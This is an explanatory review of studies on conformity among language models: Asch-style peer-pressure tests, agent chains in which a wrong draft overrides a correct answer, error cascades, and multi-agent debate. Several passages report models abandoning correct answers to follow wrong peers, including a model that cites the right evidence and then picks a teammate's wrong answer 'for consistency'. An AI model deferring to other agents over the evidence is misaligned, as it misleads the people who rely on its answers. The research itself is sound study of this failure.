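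A model's explanation does not reliably show whether its peers influenced it. When Weng and colleagues asked models why they had changed their answers, Llama 3 70B's explanations mentioned the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

### Seven wrong peers

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) reports a more controlled test of 12 models with publicly available weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and dating from 2024 and early 2025. The models answered questions from nine tasks after seeing seven peers give the same wrong letter without any reasons. One task was a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, with lines drawn as rows of equals signs. The others tested scientific knowledge and logical deduction.

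When the models had to answer with only a letter, the average conformity rate was 13.3 per cent. It fell to 6.7 per cent when they were asked to explain their reasoning before answering. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a rate of 40.8 per cent without reasoning, but no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent.

These rates are well below the 32 per cent that Soffer and colleagues cite for Asch's participants, but the comparison is loose. People found Asch's lines easy to match, whereas the smallest models matched the text version correctly only 48 per cent of the time, and random guessing would score 33 per cent. On that version, five of the 12 models conformed more often than people did. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. An uncertain model has more reason to treat its peers' answers as evidence, but more of its correct answers on hard tasks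 will also have been lucky guesses.

**Allies.** In Asch's experiment, a single accomplice who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven peers give the right answer and found no significant change in the models' average conformity, which was 13.3 per cent without the ally and 14.1 per cent with it. Five small and medium-sized models conformed more with an ally than without one. In an earlier study by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate in the trust version also rose, from about 30 to 40 per cent, when one of the six peers dissented.

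More allies did help. Among the four largest models, the rate fell from 7.1 per cent without allies to 4.3 per cent with two and 0.3 per cent with four. Among the six medium-sized models, it first rose from 10.4 to 13.5 per cent, then fell to 6.0 per cent with three allies and 2.9 per cent with four, when correct peers outnumbered wrong ones.

It may be rational for a model to be influenced only slightly by one ally. If all peers are equally reliable, one correct answer against six wrong ones hardly changes the balance of evidence. The sharp drop in conformity among people who have an ally is easier to explain as a release from normative pressure, since disagreeing is less awkward when someone else does it too. Neither point explains why some models conformed more when they had an ally.

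**Identity labels.** Soffer and colleagues also told each model that it belonged to a group and labelled its peers as members of the same group or a different one. They used three pairs of groups: the arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green, AI assistants and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models. The table gives conformity rates for answers without reasoning, averaged across the three pairs.

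| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The arbitrary colours had the largest overall effect. Models assigned to Group Blue followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4 per cent of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2 per cent of the time. A group's colour gives no information about its accuracy, so the models had no good reason to treat the two majorities differently. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Abrams and others in which people showed a much stronger bias, with conformity of 58 per cent to their own group and 8 per cent to an opposing one.

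Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often, 21.4 per cent of the time, when one member of the other group gave the right answer. If the two groups are AI agents and humans, this would mean that a lone human who corrects a group of AI agents makes another agent more likely to side with the group.

Describing the peers' safety status, even with no evidence in the prompt, also affected how often the model followed a wrong majority. When Soffer and colleagues left the model's own status unstated, the rate was 19.6 per cent if the prompt described the peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited and 6.2 per cent if it described them as lacking that status. Reasoning removed most of the differences between the three kinds of groups. The model then followed its own group 8.1 per cent of the time on average and the other group 5.6 per cent, neither significantly different from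 the 6.7 per cent without labels.

### Frontier models and plausible alternatives

The most capable models also follow their peers, but the available evidence comes from questions that often have several acceptable answers. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). The models had to choose the best word to fill a gap in a sentence.

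The researchers first had each model fill the gap freely 100 times to see which words it preferred. They then had it choose from four words 100 times alone. They repeated this choice 100 times for each group size, after listing the answers of one, two, five or ten other "participants", who all chose a word that the model had picked less often alone. They measured how much that word's share of the model's answers rose.

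One sentence described how a student felt on finding trigonometry problems in an exam. Alone, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety". It chose "anxiety" in 22 per cent of trials after one participant had done so, in 66 per cent after two and in 96 per cent after five. With ten participants, the figure fell to 68 per cent. When the participants chose "excitement", the model never chose it.

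The same pattern held across all six models and ten sentences. With ten participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often on average if they had used both words when filling the gap freely. If they had never used the group's word, the shift to it from their favourite word was 30 points for a close synonym, 24 points for a word with a partly similar meaning and about zero for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models had used themselves, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted most, by 73.

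The average shift grew with group size up to five participants, but changed by less than three points between five and ten. In Asch's experiments with people, conformity stopped growing at three opponents.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate a shift between words the model already uses with informational influence, and a shift to a new word with something closer to normative influence. The design can't establish this, because a synonym the model hadn't used may be a good answer, and several people choosing it is evidence that it fits. The figures also aren't comparable with the 13.3 per cent in the September study, because most of the changes weren't errors. The words with very different meanings are closest to Asch's clearly wrong lines, and the models' answers hardly changed with those words. The study therefore doesn't show how often current frontier models abandon a correct answer to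 a difficult factual question.

### When does following the majority reduce accuracy?

A conformity rate measures only the damage that a wrong majority does, but the same willingness to switch can also correct mistakes. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly alone and then sees a unanimous majority's answer to each one. When it disagrees with the majority, it switches 30 per cent of the time, whether the majority is right or wrong. If the majority's errors are unrelated to the model's, the results are as follows.

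| How often the majority is right | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Model's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, as in Asch's critical rounds | 210 | 0 | 49% |
| 40% | 126 | 36 | 61% |
| 70% | 63 | 63 | 70% |
| 90% | 21 | 81 | 76% |

The conformity rate is 30 per cent in every row. If c is the chance that the model switches to the majority's answer, m is the majority's accuracy and p is the model's own accuracy, then switching changes accuracy by c(m − p). Following the majority therefore helps whenever the majority is more accurate than the model. This is true even if their errors overlap, because overlap reduces the number of right answers lost and the number of wrong answers corrected by the same amount.

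The calculation assumes that models follow right and wrong majorities equally readily. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four small models, 2,500 questions and six scripted peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, the models changed 62.9 per cent of their initially correct answers to wrong ones, up from 15.6 per cent in the baseline. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5 per cent of their initially wrong answers, up from 32.7 per cent.

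The increase was therefore 47.3 points in the harmful direction and 18.8 in the beneficial one, but the mixed-group baseline exaggerates the difference. Three peers in the mixed group already supported the right answer, so an all-correct group added only three votes for it, while an all-wrong group removed those three and usually gave one wrong answer five more. The final rates, 62.9 and 51.5 per cent, are much closer. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that could help the model solve them.

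At these final rates, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time would benefit from a unanimous majority that is right more than 74 per cent of the time, assuming the model's errors are unrelated to the majority's. The threshold varies by model. Qwen2.5-7B followed wrong majorities 95.5 per cent of the time and right ones 98.2 per cent, so its threshold would be about 69 per cent. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest conformity rate, following wrong majorities 18.4 per cent of the time, but it accepted only 5.0 per cent of corrections, so it would have the highest threshold, at about 90 per cent.

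Asking the models in the same study to think step by step had a similar drawback. It cut harmful revisions under a wrong majority from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but it also made the models accept fewer corrections. Soffer and colleagues showed models only wrong majorities, so the benefit they found from reasoning doesn't account for lost corrections.

Neither rate counts changes from one wrong answer to another. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, 56.8 per cent of initially wrong answers changed to the peers' wrong answer when all six peers agreed on it, while 20.7 per cent changed to a different wrong answer when the peers were split. These changes don't reduce the model's own accuracy, but they can harm a group that votes, because a wrong answer is more likely to win when several models give it than when their mistakes differ.

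Another benchmark, KAIROS, uses peers that disagree among themselves and have a history with the model. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), five small and medium-sized models usually lost more correct answers than they gained. This is partly because the peers are right only about a third of the time, since each peer's behaviour is drawn at random from three options and only one leads to the right answer. Most models would lose accuracy by following such peers, even if they accepted right and wrong answers equally readily.

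The history of agreement between the models and their peers affected the results. Against a plausible wrong alternative, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5 per cent of its correct answers when its peers had never agreed with it before, and 54.0 per cent when they had always agreed with it. Song and colleagues call this trust, but the history records how often the peers had agreed with the model, not how often they had been right.

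### Is it really the majority that changes the answer?

A conformity prompt repeats a wrong answer several times, which might change the model's response even without peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) compared prompts with and without peers, using six small models and the same questions as Qu and colleagues. When asked to double-check their answers, the models abandoned 10.3 per cent of their correct ones. They abandoned 66.5 per cent when the prompt also repeated a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone. Attributing the repeated answers to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered that share to 57.4 per cent, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent.

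Most of the effect therefore didn't require a visible majority. Repetition wasn't essential either, since in a separate test with two of the models, a single unattributed line changed 91.6 per cent of correct answers, compared with 51.3 per cent for one named speaker. Hu and Qu suggest that the models may treat any statement of an answer as evidence. But a bare "The answer is B" in a user's message could also look like a hint from the user or an instruction to agree. If so, removing the peers still leaves the user as a source of social influence.

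When Hu and Qu described the repeated answer as an unrelated random string, the two models still abandoned 52.0 per cent of their correct answers, down from 97.0 per cent without the description. Both readings are less convincing because the models only partly ignored text that was plainly irrelevant.

A language model might also be continuing a pattern, adding another C to a list in which seven participants all answer C. This can't be the full explanation, because Soffer and colleagues found very different rates for Blue and Green majorities that gave exactly the same letters.

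The multiple-choice format could matter too, since it presents the wrong answer as one of a few acceptable replies. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the format simplifies how people normally use these models. Hu and Qu hid the options from two models and still found harmful revisions in 75.4 per cent of cases, so the effect doesn't depend on answer letters. But a multiple-choice answer is still far shorter than a piece of code or a medical report, where a model could accept part of a peer's work and reject the rest.

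Models may also recognise the experiment. Asch's study appears in many textbooks, so a model that identifies it could reproduce the known result from its training text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested this for several classic experiments, including Asch's, by varying whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the task looked unfamiliar. Some of the effects depended on whether the experiment was named, and the paper suggests that these may be responses to being tested. Hu and Qu doubt that recognition explains most of their own results, because repeated answers had similar effects when there were no peers, and even when the wrong answer appeared in what looked like a corrupted log file.

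Scripted peers are a smaller problem for measuring a single response. Soffer and colleagues argue that a model can't tell a scripted answer from a live agent's answer if the text is identical. But experiments with scripted peers don't measure how often live peers would all give the same wrong answer. If this happened on 2 per cent of the questions that a model gets right alone, a conformity rate of 13.3 per cent would mean that the model lost only about 0.3 per cent of its correct answers. The frequency can change, however, because live agents that see one another's answers can turn one early mistake into a unanimous majority.

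## What happens when agents work in a chain?

A scripted majority shows a model many matching answers at once. In a working chain, an agent often receives a message from only one predecessor, but the message may be a full draft with reasons. Suppose one loan agent writes an assessment and passes it to a second, which also has the applicant's bank statements and makes the final decision. According to the theory of the value of information, the assessment can't make the second agent's decisions worse on average if the agent is free to ignore it. The second agent can use the assessment if it is sound and fall back on the bank statements if it is wrong.

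### One draft and one decision

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can ignore a wrong draft, using 750 questions from five benchmarks. BIRD requires writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages. GPT-4o mini drafted an answer to each question, with its reasoning. The share of wrong drafts ranged from 13 per cent on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61 per cent on BIRD.

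Five models acted as receivers: GPT-4o mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each had the passages or database description it needed and answered the same question with and without the draft. In a further test, some receivers saw a draft rewritten to reverse its conclusion, from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Gong and colleagues counted a question as solvable alone if the receiver got it right in at least two of three runs without the draft. With the draft, the five receivers got 297 of 2,667 such cases wrong, or 11.1 per cent. The highest error rate was 32 per cent, for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

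These percentages understate the effect of a wrong draft, because they also cover questions for which the draft was right. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Gong and colleagues looked only at questions that the receiver could answer correctly alone but the draft got wrong. After reading the draft, GPT-4o mini lost 27 per cent of its correct answers, DeepSeek 16 per cent and Kimi 4 per cent. Without a draft, none lost more than 2 per cent.

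In 77 of 82 audited cases (94 per cent), the receiver switched to the specific wrong answer in the draft, so the receivers were not just confused by extra text. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on HotpotQA with the reversed drafts also supports this.

| Original draft | No draft shown | Original draft shown | Reversed draft shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |

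Reversing a draft also meant rewriting much of its reasoning. In a stricter version, Gong and colleagues changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. This still caused significantly more errors in four of nine combinations of receiver and benchmark, but on BIRD it changed only one of 113 correct answers. A stated conclusion can therefore sway a receiver by itself, though supporting reasons make it more influential.

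Drafts also helped receivers correct many mistakes. When receivers had their own evidence, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and seeing the draft lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Wrong drafts from Kimi lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 22.8 points on LBMusique questions that GPT-4o mini could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the others. When a wrong draft helped, the right answer usually appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver apparently picked it out.

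### Does the receiver defer to a teammate?

Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong HotpotQA drafts as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source. GPT-4o mini gave up between 25 and 28 per cent of its correct answers in each case, and it still gave up 25 per cent when told that the evidence took precedence over the draft. Normative influence is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the label should have mattered if the model were deferring to a colleague. This is in line with Hu and Qu's finding that repeated answers sway models even without a speaker.

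A receiver might also change its answer just because the prompt asks for a review. To test this, Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the same review instructions with and without a draft. Among HotpotQA questions with wrong drafts, 34 answers were right without the draft and wrong with it, while only five showed the reverse. Making the receiver commit to an answer before reading the draft didn't protect correct answers.

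Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce overrides. On HotpotQA, none of the four models tested showed a significant reduction, and GPT-5.4's override rate rose from 15 to 32 per cent. On LBMusique, step-by-step reasoning roughly halved Kimi's rate, but Kimi still gave up nearly half of the answers at stake.

Part of the reason is that GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 usually skipped the requested reasoning when they followed a wrong draft. DeepSeek and Kimi did reason, and nearly always cited the relevant evidence before adopting the wrong answer. One question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was the director from the United States. DeepSeek noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, remarked that the teammate "oddly picks" Wang, and then chose Wang "for consistency".

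Reasoning worked much better against errors the researchers had planted than against natural ones. With planted errors, it cut DeepSeek's override rate on HotpotQA from 45 to 9 per cent. The difference may arise because natural errors cluster on questions with a tempting wrong answer, which can mislead the receiver as well as the sender. If so, experiments that assign arbitrary wrong answers to scripted peers may overstate how well reasoning protects agents in real chains.

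### What would removing the drafts achieve?

Gong and colleagues knew which drafts were wrong, so they could calculate how much GPT-4o mini would gain if a perfect filter removed only those drafts. The table compares this gain with the effect of removing every draft.

| Benchmark | Drafts that were wrong | Accuracy change on those questions when drafts are removed | Accuracy change on all questions when all drafts are removed |
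|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | +10.9 points | −1.3 points |
| LBMusique | 44% | +6.7 points | −7.7 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13% | +1.7 points | −21.8 points |

Removing correct drafts lowered scores by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, far more than removing wrong ones raised them, so a realistic filter has to be accurate. For its gains to offset its losses, about 66 per cent of the drafts it removes must be wrong on BIRD, and about 94 per cent on 2WikiMultihopQA. Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector. Of the drafts it flagged, 92 per cent were wrong on BIRD, but only 35 per cent on 2WikiMultihopQA, where there were few wrong drafts to find.

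Many errors also had little to do with the draft. When the researchers both removed the wrong drafts and replaced GPT-4o mini with another model, accuracy on those questions rose by 22 to 31 points.

### The same four agents in 24 orders

With more than two agents, the order in which they act may affect the outcome. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, using a chain much like the loan queue. Four agents assessed synthetic credit applications as Regulator, Data Scientist, Risk Manager and Consumer Advocate. Each saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The 5,760 applications covered every combination of a fixed set of incomes, credit scores, loan sizes and personal details, and the researchers ran them all through each order.

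With the small Llama 3.2 3B model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4 to 95.4 per cent across the 24 possible orders. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5 to 93.2 per cent, a spread of 21.7 points. Qwen 2.5 72B varied by about as much over the eight orders tested. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a spread of only 14 points for models of this size and doesn't explain the difference. The appendix figure is easier to trust because the appendix lists the highest and lowest rates.

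Approval was lowest when the Risk Manager read the file first and highest when the Data Scientist did, so an applicant's chances could depend on which agent started the chain.

In chains of large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent of errors. Bajaj and colleagues interpret this as an information cascade, in which the first decision passes unchanged to the end. But the agents in all four roles ran on the same model and read the same application, so they might have agreed without seeing one another's work. Measuring how often they agree when they judge separately would test this. The researchers ran a version of the system in which they did so, but report only the approval rate after a judge had combined the four verdicts, not how often the agents agreed.

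The effect of order indirectly tests whether later agents follow earlier ones. If the agents ignored one another, the final decision would depend only on which role came last, not on which went first. If they agreed only because one model reaches the same verdict in every role, changing the order could hardly move the approval rate by 21.7 points. Taken at face value, the two results mean that at least a fifth of the applications were approved almost unanimously in one order and rejected almost unanimously in another, so later agents must have followed earlier ones in those cases. On the remaining applications, the agents may have agreed only because they all run on the same model.

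However, the reported results are not fully consistent. The first agent sees only the application. If the others almost always copy it, a chain should approve about as many applications as its first role would approve alone. The four roles' approval rates when working alone would then have to differ by about 22 points, but Bajaj and colleagues describe those rates as much closer together than the rates in the chains. Either the agents agreed less often in some orders, or the roles differed more on their own than described.

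The chain also differs from the cascades in economic theory because no agent had private evidence to ignore. The agents' roles had different priorities, so an early agent could influence how later ones read the same facts. For example, Bajaj and colleagues found that a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" led later Risk Managers to deny 23 per cent more applications than neutral wording did.

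### An early influence that fades

Chains don't always preserve the first agent's view. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026), three agents judged in turn whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials. The agents ran on various combinations of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three received the same public record, and the second and third also received the previous agent's position, confidence and reason.

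The researchers showed extra one-sided material to the first agent only and compared the result with an identical chain that never saw it. On a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour), the material shifted the first agent by 0.171, the second by 0.105 and the third by 0.078, less than half as much as the first. When every agent saw the material, the second and third agents shifted by an average of 0.032 more.

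To find out why the influence faded, Hsu and colleagues compared each agent's position with what the same model had concluded from the public record alone. When an agent inherited a position that differed from that conclusion, it changed the position 42 per cent of the time. On average, it moved about a quarter of the way back towards its own reading, with larger corrections when the gap was wider. The agents seem to have returned partly to the evidence, although the test can't rule out a return to each model's usual position on such cases.

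The first agent's influence was still detectable at the end, but three agents are too few to show whether it would eventually disappear. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence and not accuracy.

The two chains differed in several ways that could explain why the agents in one kept an early view and those in the other moved away from it. The credit agents saw all the earlier opinions and had to approve or deny. The agents in the recall study saw only the previous opinion and used a seven-point scale, so they could correct it slightly without reversing it. Their instructions also told them to treat the inherited view as reference material and form their own judgement. This may have helped them move away from the early view, but a similar instruction had little effect on GPT-4o mini in the experiments by Gong and colleagues.

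### What later agents can check

An agent can return to the evidence only if it has access to it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain in which later agents lacked that access because each agent saw only its predecessor's output. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer checked that the report was consistent.

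Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher agent's output, and 60.7 per cent of them survived in the final report. In one example, they change a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an increase of 8.3 per cent, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves a report that is consistent but wrong.

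The errors also became harder to recognise. GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0 per cent of them in the researcher's output but only 50.9 per cent in the reviewer's. When an automatic check compared figures with reference values after each handoff and passed corrections on, 16.2 per cent of the errors survived. When the same check ran only at the end, 58.4 per cent survived. The design favours early checks, because no agent came after the final check to make a correction. Still, the first check alone caught about three quarters of the errors before the analyst used them.

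The overrides on HotpotQA show that access to the source is not enough. But the receivers there kept most of the answers they could work out alone, which an agent without the source could not have done.

### Verdicts, reasons and shared models

In the recall study, the reasons agents gave were the main influence on later agents. Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different parts of the message removed, and measured how far the later agents moved from their own reading of the evidence. The average shift was 0.097 with the full message, 0.067 with only the reason and 0.021 with only the position and confidence. A written reason often implies a conclusion, so the experiment can't separate the force of an argument from its wording. Only 4.9 per cent of the reasons repeated a specific claim from the one-sided material, but the reasons became more negative in tone.

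Passing on the reasoning behind a verdict can either help or mislead the next agent, which complicates cascade theory's lesson that sharing evidence helps later agents reach the truth. If the first loan agent passes on only "reject", the second can easily disregard a mistaken verdict, but it doesn't learn of any forged document the first agent found. A full explanation passes on that finding but can also make a mistake more persuasive. For example, the reasoning in Kimi's wrong drafts helped with difficult questions, while their conclusions did harm on easier ones.

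An agent is more likely to copy the position it inherits when it runs on the same model as the sender. In the recall study, when the inherited position differed from the receiver's own reading, receivers adopted it 76 per cent of the time if they ran on the sender's model and 53 per cent of the time if they ran on a different one. Single-model chains still moved back towards the evidence, and Hsu and colleagues found no significant difference between them and mixed chains in how much of the shift remained.

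### How often agents correct one another

Whether an error lasts also depends on how often each agent corrects what it receives. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each saw the original question and all earlier answers. Over three agents, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35 per cent of these claims, weakened 19 per cent, left 21 per cent as uncorrected errors and made 7 per cent worse.

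Some of the improvement came from agents deleting another 11 per cent of the claims. The error score fell, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The main experiment also can't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model, because GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Jamshidi and colleagues separately tested all six orders and found that the last model mattered most. Chains ending in Llama had final error scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending in GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 still did better in last place than in first, where its score was about 0.42. This suggests that more than half of the original fall in error came from revising earlier answers and the rest from ending with Llama.

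In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how an error spreads among agents that exchange messages over several rounds. An agent that reads an error from another agent adopts it with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ depends on how the agents are connected. For two agents that read each other's messages, ρ is 1, so the error spreads if agents are more likely to adopt it than to drop it. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is 0, because no later agent can pass the error back to an earlier one. The error can't keep circulating in such a chain, but it can still travel from the first agent to the last.

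How far an error spreads then depends mostly on β. For one layered arrangement of agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 and δ at only 0.005. If each agent in a one-way chain had a single chance to adopt an error, the error would reach the fifth agent about 72 per cent of the time with β at 0.92, but only 13 per cent of the time with β at 0.6.

These rates can differ between agents, so an average may hide a weak agent. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how each agent responded to errors in its input and combined the results to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of workflow. The predicted ranking of conditions correlated with the observed ranking at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the outcome directly.

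## Does discussion among agents correct errors or spread them?

In a one-way chain, an agent that makes a mistake gets no feedback from the agents that read its answer. A discussion gives that agent a chance to correct itself, but it can also spread the mistake to agents that had avoided it. The most studied form is multi-agent debate. Several agents, often running on the same model, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a few rounds, a program selects the majority answer. Despite the name, the agents don't have to take opposing sides.

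Du and colleagues introduced debate among agents in 2023. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), they reported that it made GPT-3.5 agents better at arithmetic, reasoning and writing biographies. Critics later pointed out that a debating group produces many answers, so it may beat a single agent only because it can take a vote. With the same amount of computation, debate among copies of one model often does no better than a vote without debate.

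### How much of the gain comes from the vote?

To separate the two effects, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares the votes of five agents before and after discussion, using two small models and seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
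| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on one task, arithmetic. The plain vote was right 99 per cent of the time on that task, but the vote after two rounds of discussion was right only 76 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent (81 per cent). On the other six tasks, the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate, at around 73 per cent. Llama's plain vote beat the vote after two rounds on five of the seven tasks. Discussion therefore either didn't help or did harm in these tests, although small differences mean little with only 100 to 300 questions per task.

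### Why discussion may leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of seven for the right answer and three for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.7. In each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads, including its own. If five agents all start with these counts, each will read, on average, 3.5 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones in the first round. Its expected counts become 10.5 and 4.5, so its expected chance of being right is still 0.7.

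In any particular discussion, the agent may become more accurate after reading five right answers or less accurate after reading five wrong ones, but these changes cancel out on average. Its accuracy is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. The theorem requires each agent to read others that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This condition is met when identical agents all read one another. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for agents that differ, in which the expected value of a collective measure of belief stays constant.

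The most important assumption is that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Each answer adds one to the count for that answer, whatever reasons come with it. The agents also treat every round's answers as new evidence, even if their peers are only repeating their earlier answers.

Choi and colleagues locked each Qwen agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised accuracy after five rounds from about 71 to 83 per cent, well above the plain vote. Locking requires an answer key, so the result only shows how much discussion could achieve if agents never gave up a right answer. Two practical substitutes nudged agents towards the previous round's majority and raised accuracy to between 75 and 76 per cent, still slightly below the plain vote.

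This theorem is compatible with one by Hu and colleagues (2025) that seems to contradict it, because the two make different assumptions about what agents learn from an answer. In Hu and colleagues' model, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes it, agents use one another's responses to infer an underlying concept, and under certain conditions the outcome can be better than the initial vote. Which theorem applies to a real system is an empirical question.

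### Agreement without better answers

Even if discussion leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged, it can make the final vote less accurate, because the agents no longer judge independently. In Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from different companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after reading one another's verdicts and short excerpts of reasoning. One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By the third round, all the wrong decisions were unanimous, although at least one model had dissented from about two thirds of them before the discussion.

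Much of this agreement arose without any input from peers. When the judges looked at the code a second time on their own, unanimity rose 80 per cent as much as in the full discussion. It rose 91.5 per cent as much when they saw their peers' real verdicts without reasons. Shu also showed the judges random verdicts with stock justifications, and about 90 per cent of the resulting changes followed the random majority. The judges changed about the same number of verdicts in all these conditions. A second look seems to make judges willing to change their verdicts, and the verdicts they are shown then influence the direction of the change.

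These figures cover fewer than half of the 600 pieces of code, because Shu dropped every case where a judge's response was unreadable. Unreadable responses were much more common on code the judges had disagreed about, so the results come mostly from easier cases.

### What happens to wrong majorities and correct minorities?

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) follows groups of three, five or seven agents through up to five rounds of debate. It reports each outcome as a share of all debates. The table converts these shares into the chance that a wrong initial majority was corrected and the chance that a right one held.

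| Task | Initial majority right | Wrong majorities that recovered | Right majorities that held | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 37% | 20% | 95% | 48% |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 41% | 42% | 88% | 61% |
| Combining facts (MuSiQue) | 21% | 21% | 92% | 36% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54% | 29% | 97% | 66% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 7% | 61% | 95% | 63% |
| Ethics | 71% | 11% | 83% | 62% |
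| All | 39% | 34% | 91% | 56% |

Groups usually kept the initial majority's answer when it was right, but they also kept it two thirds of the time when it was wrong. Even so, the final answer was right more often than the initial majority's on every task except ethics. These results seem much more favorable to discussion than those of *Debate or Vote*.

Part of the improvement probably didn't come from argument. Some agents could search documents or use a calculator, and access to documents cut the failure rate on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Agents also failed to give an answer at some point in 46 per cent of debates. The 7 per cent for medicine is far below what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions, so many of those "wrong majorities" may have been missing answers that agents later supplied.

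A correct minority always loses a plain vote, so discussion can only help it. In 5.8 per cent of debates, only a minority started with the right answer but the group ended with it. In 13.5 per cent, a correct minority lost. Correct minorities won about 41 per cent of the time in groups of three, 22 per cent in groups of five and 12 per cent in groups of seven. These rates are rough, because the figures for ethics imply that Pitre and colleagues also counted some debates in which the initial majority was right as losses for a correct minority.

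The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the outcome was right. It rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended wrong and 5.5 points in those that ended right. By the final round, it averaged 89 per cent for wrong outcomes and 93 per cent for right ones.

In human groups, too, a correct minority often fails to persuade the others. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human discussions with discussions among three agents, using a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. When one agent started with the right answer, the group's average final score was below that agent's initial score in 46 to 51 per cent of cases. For people, the range was 53 to 79 per cent, based on fewer than a hundred groups.

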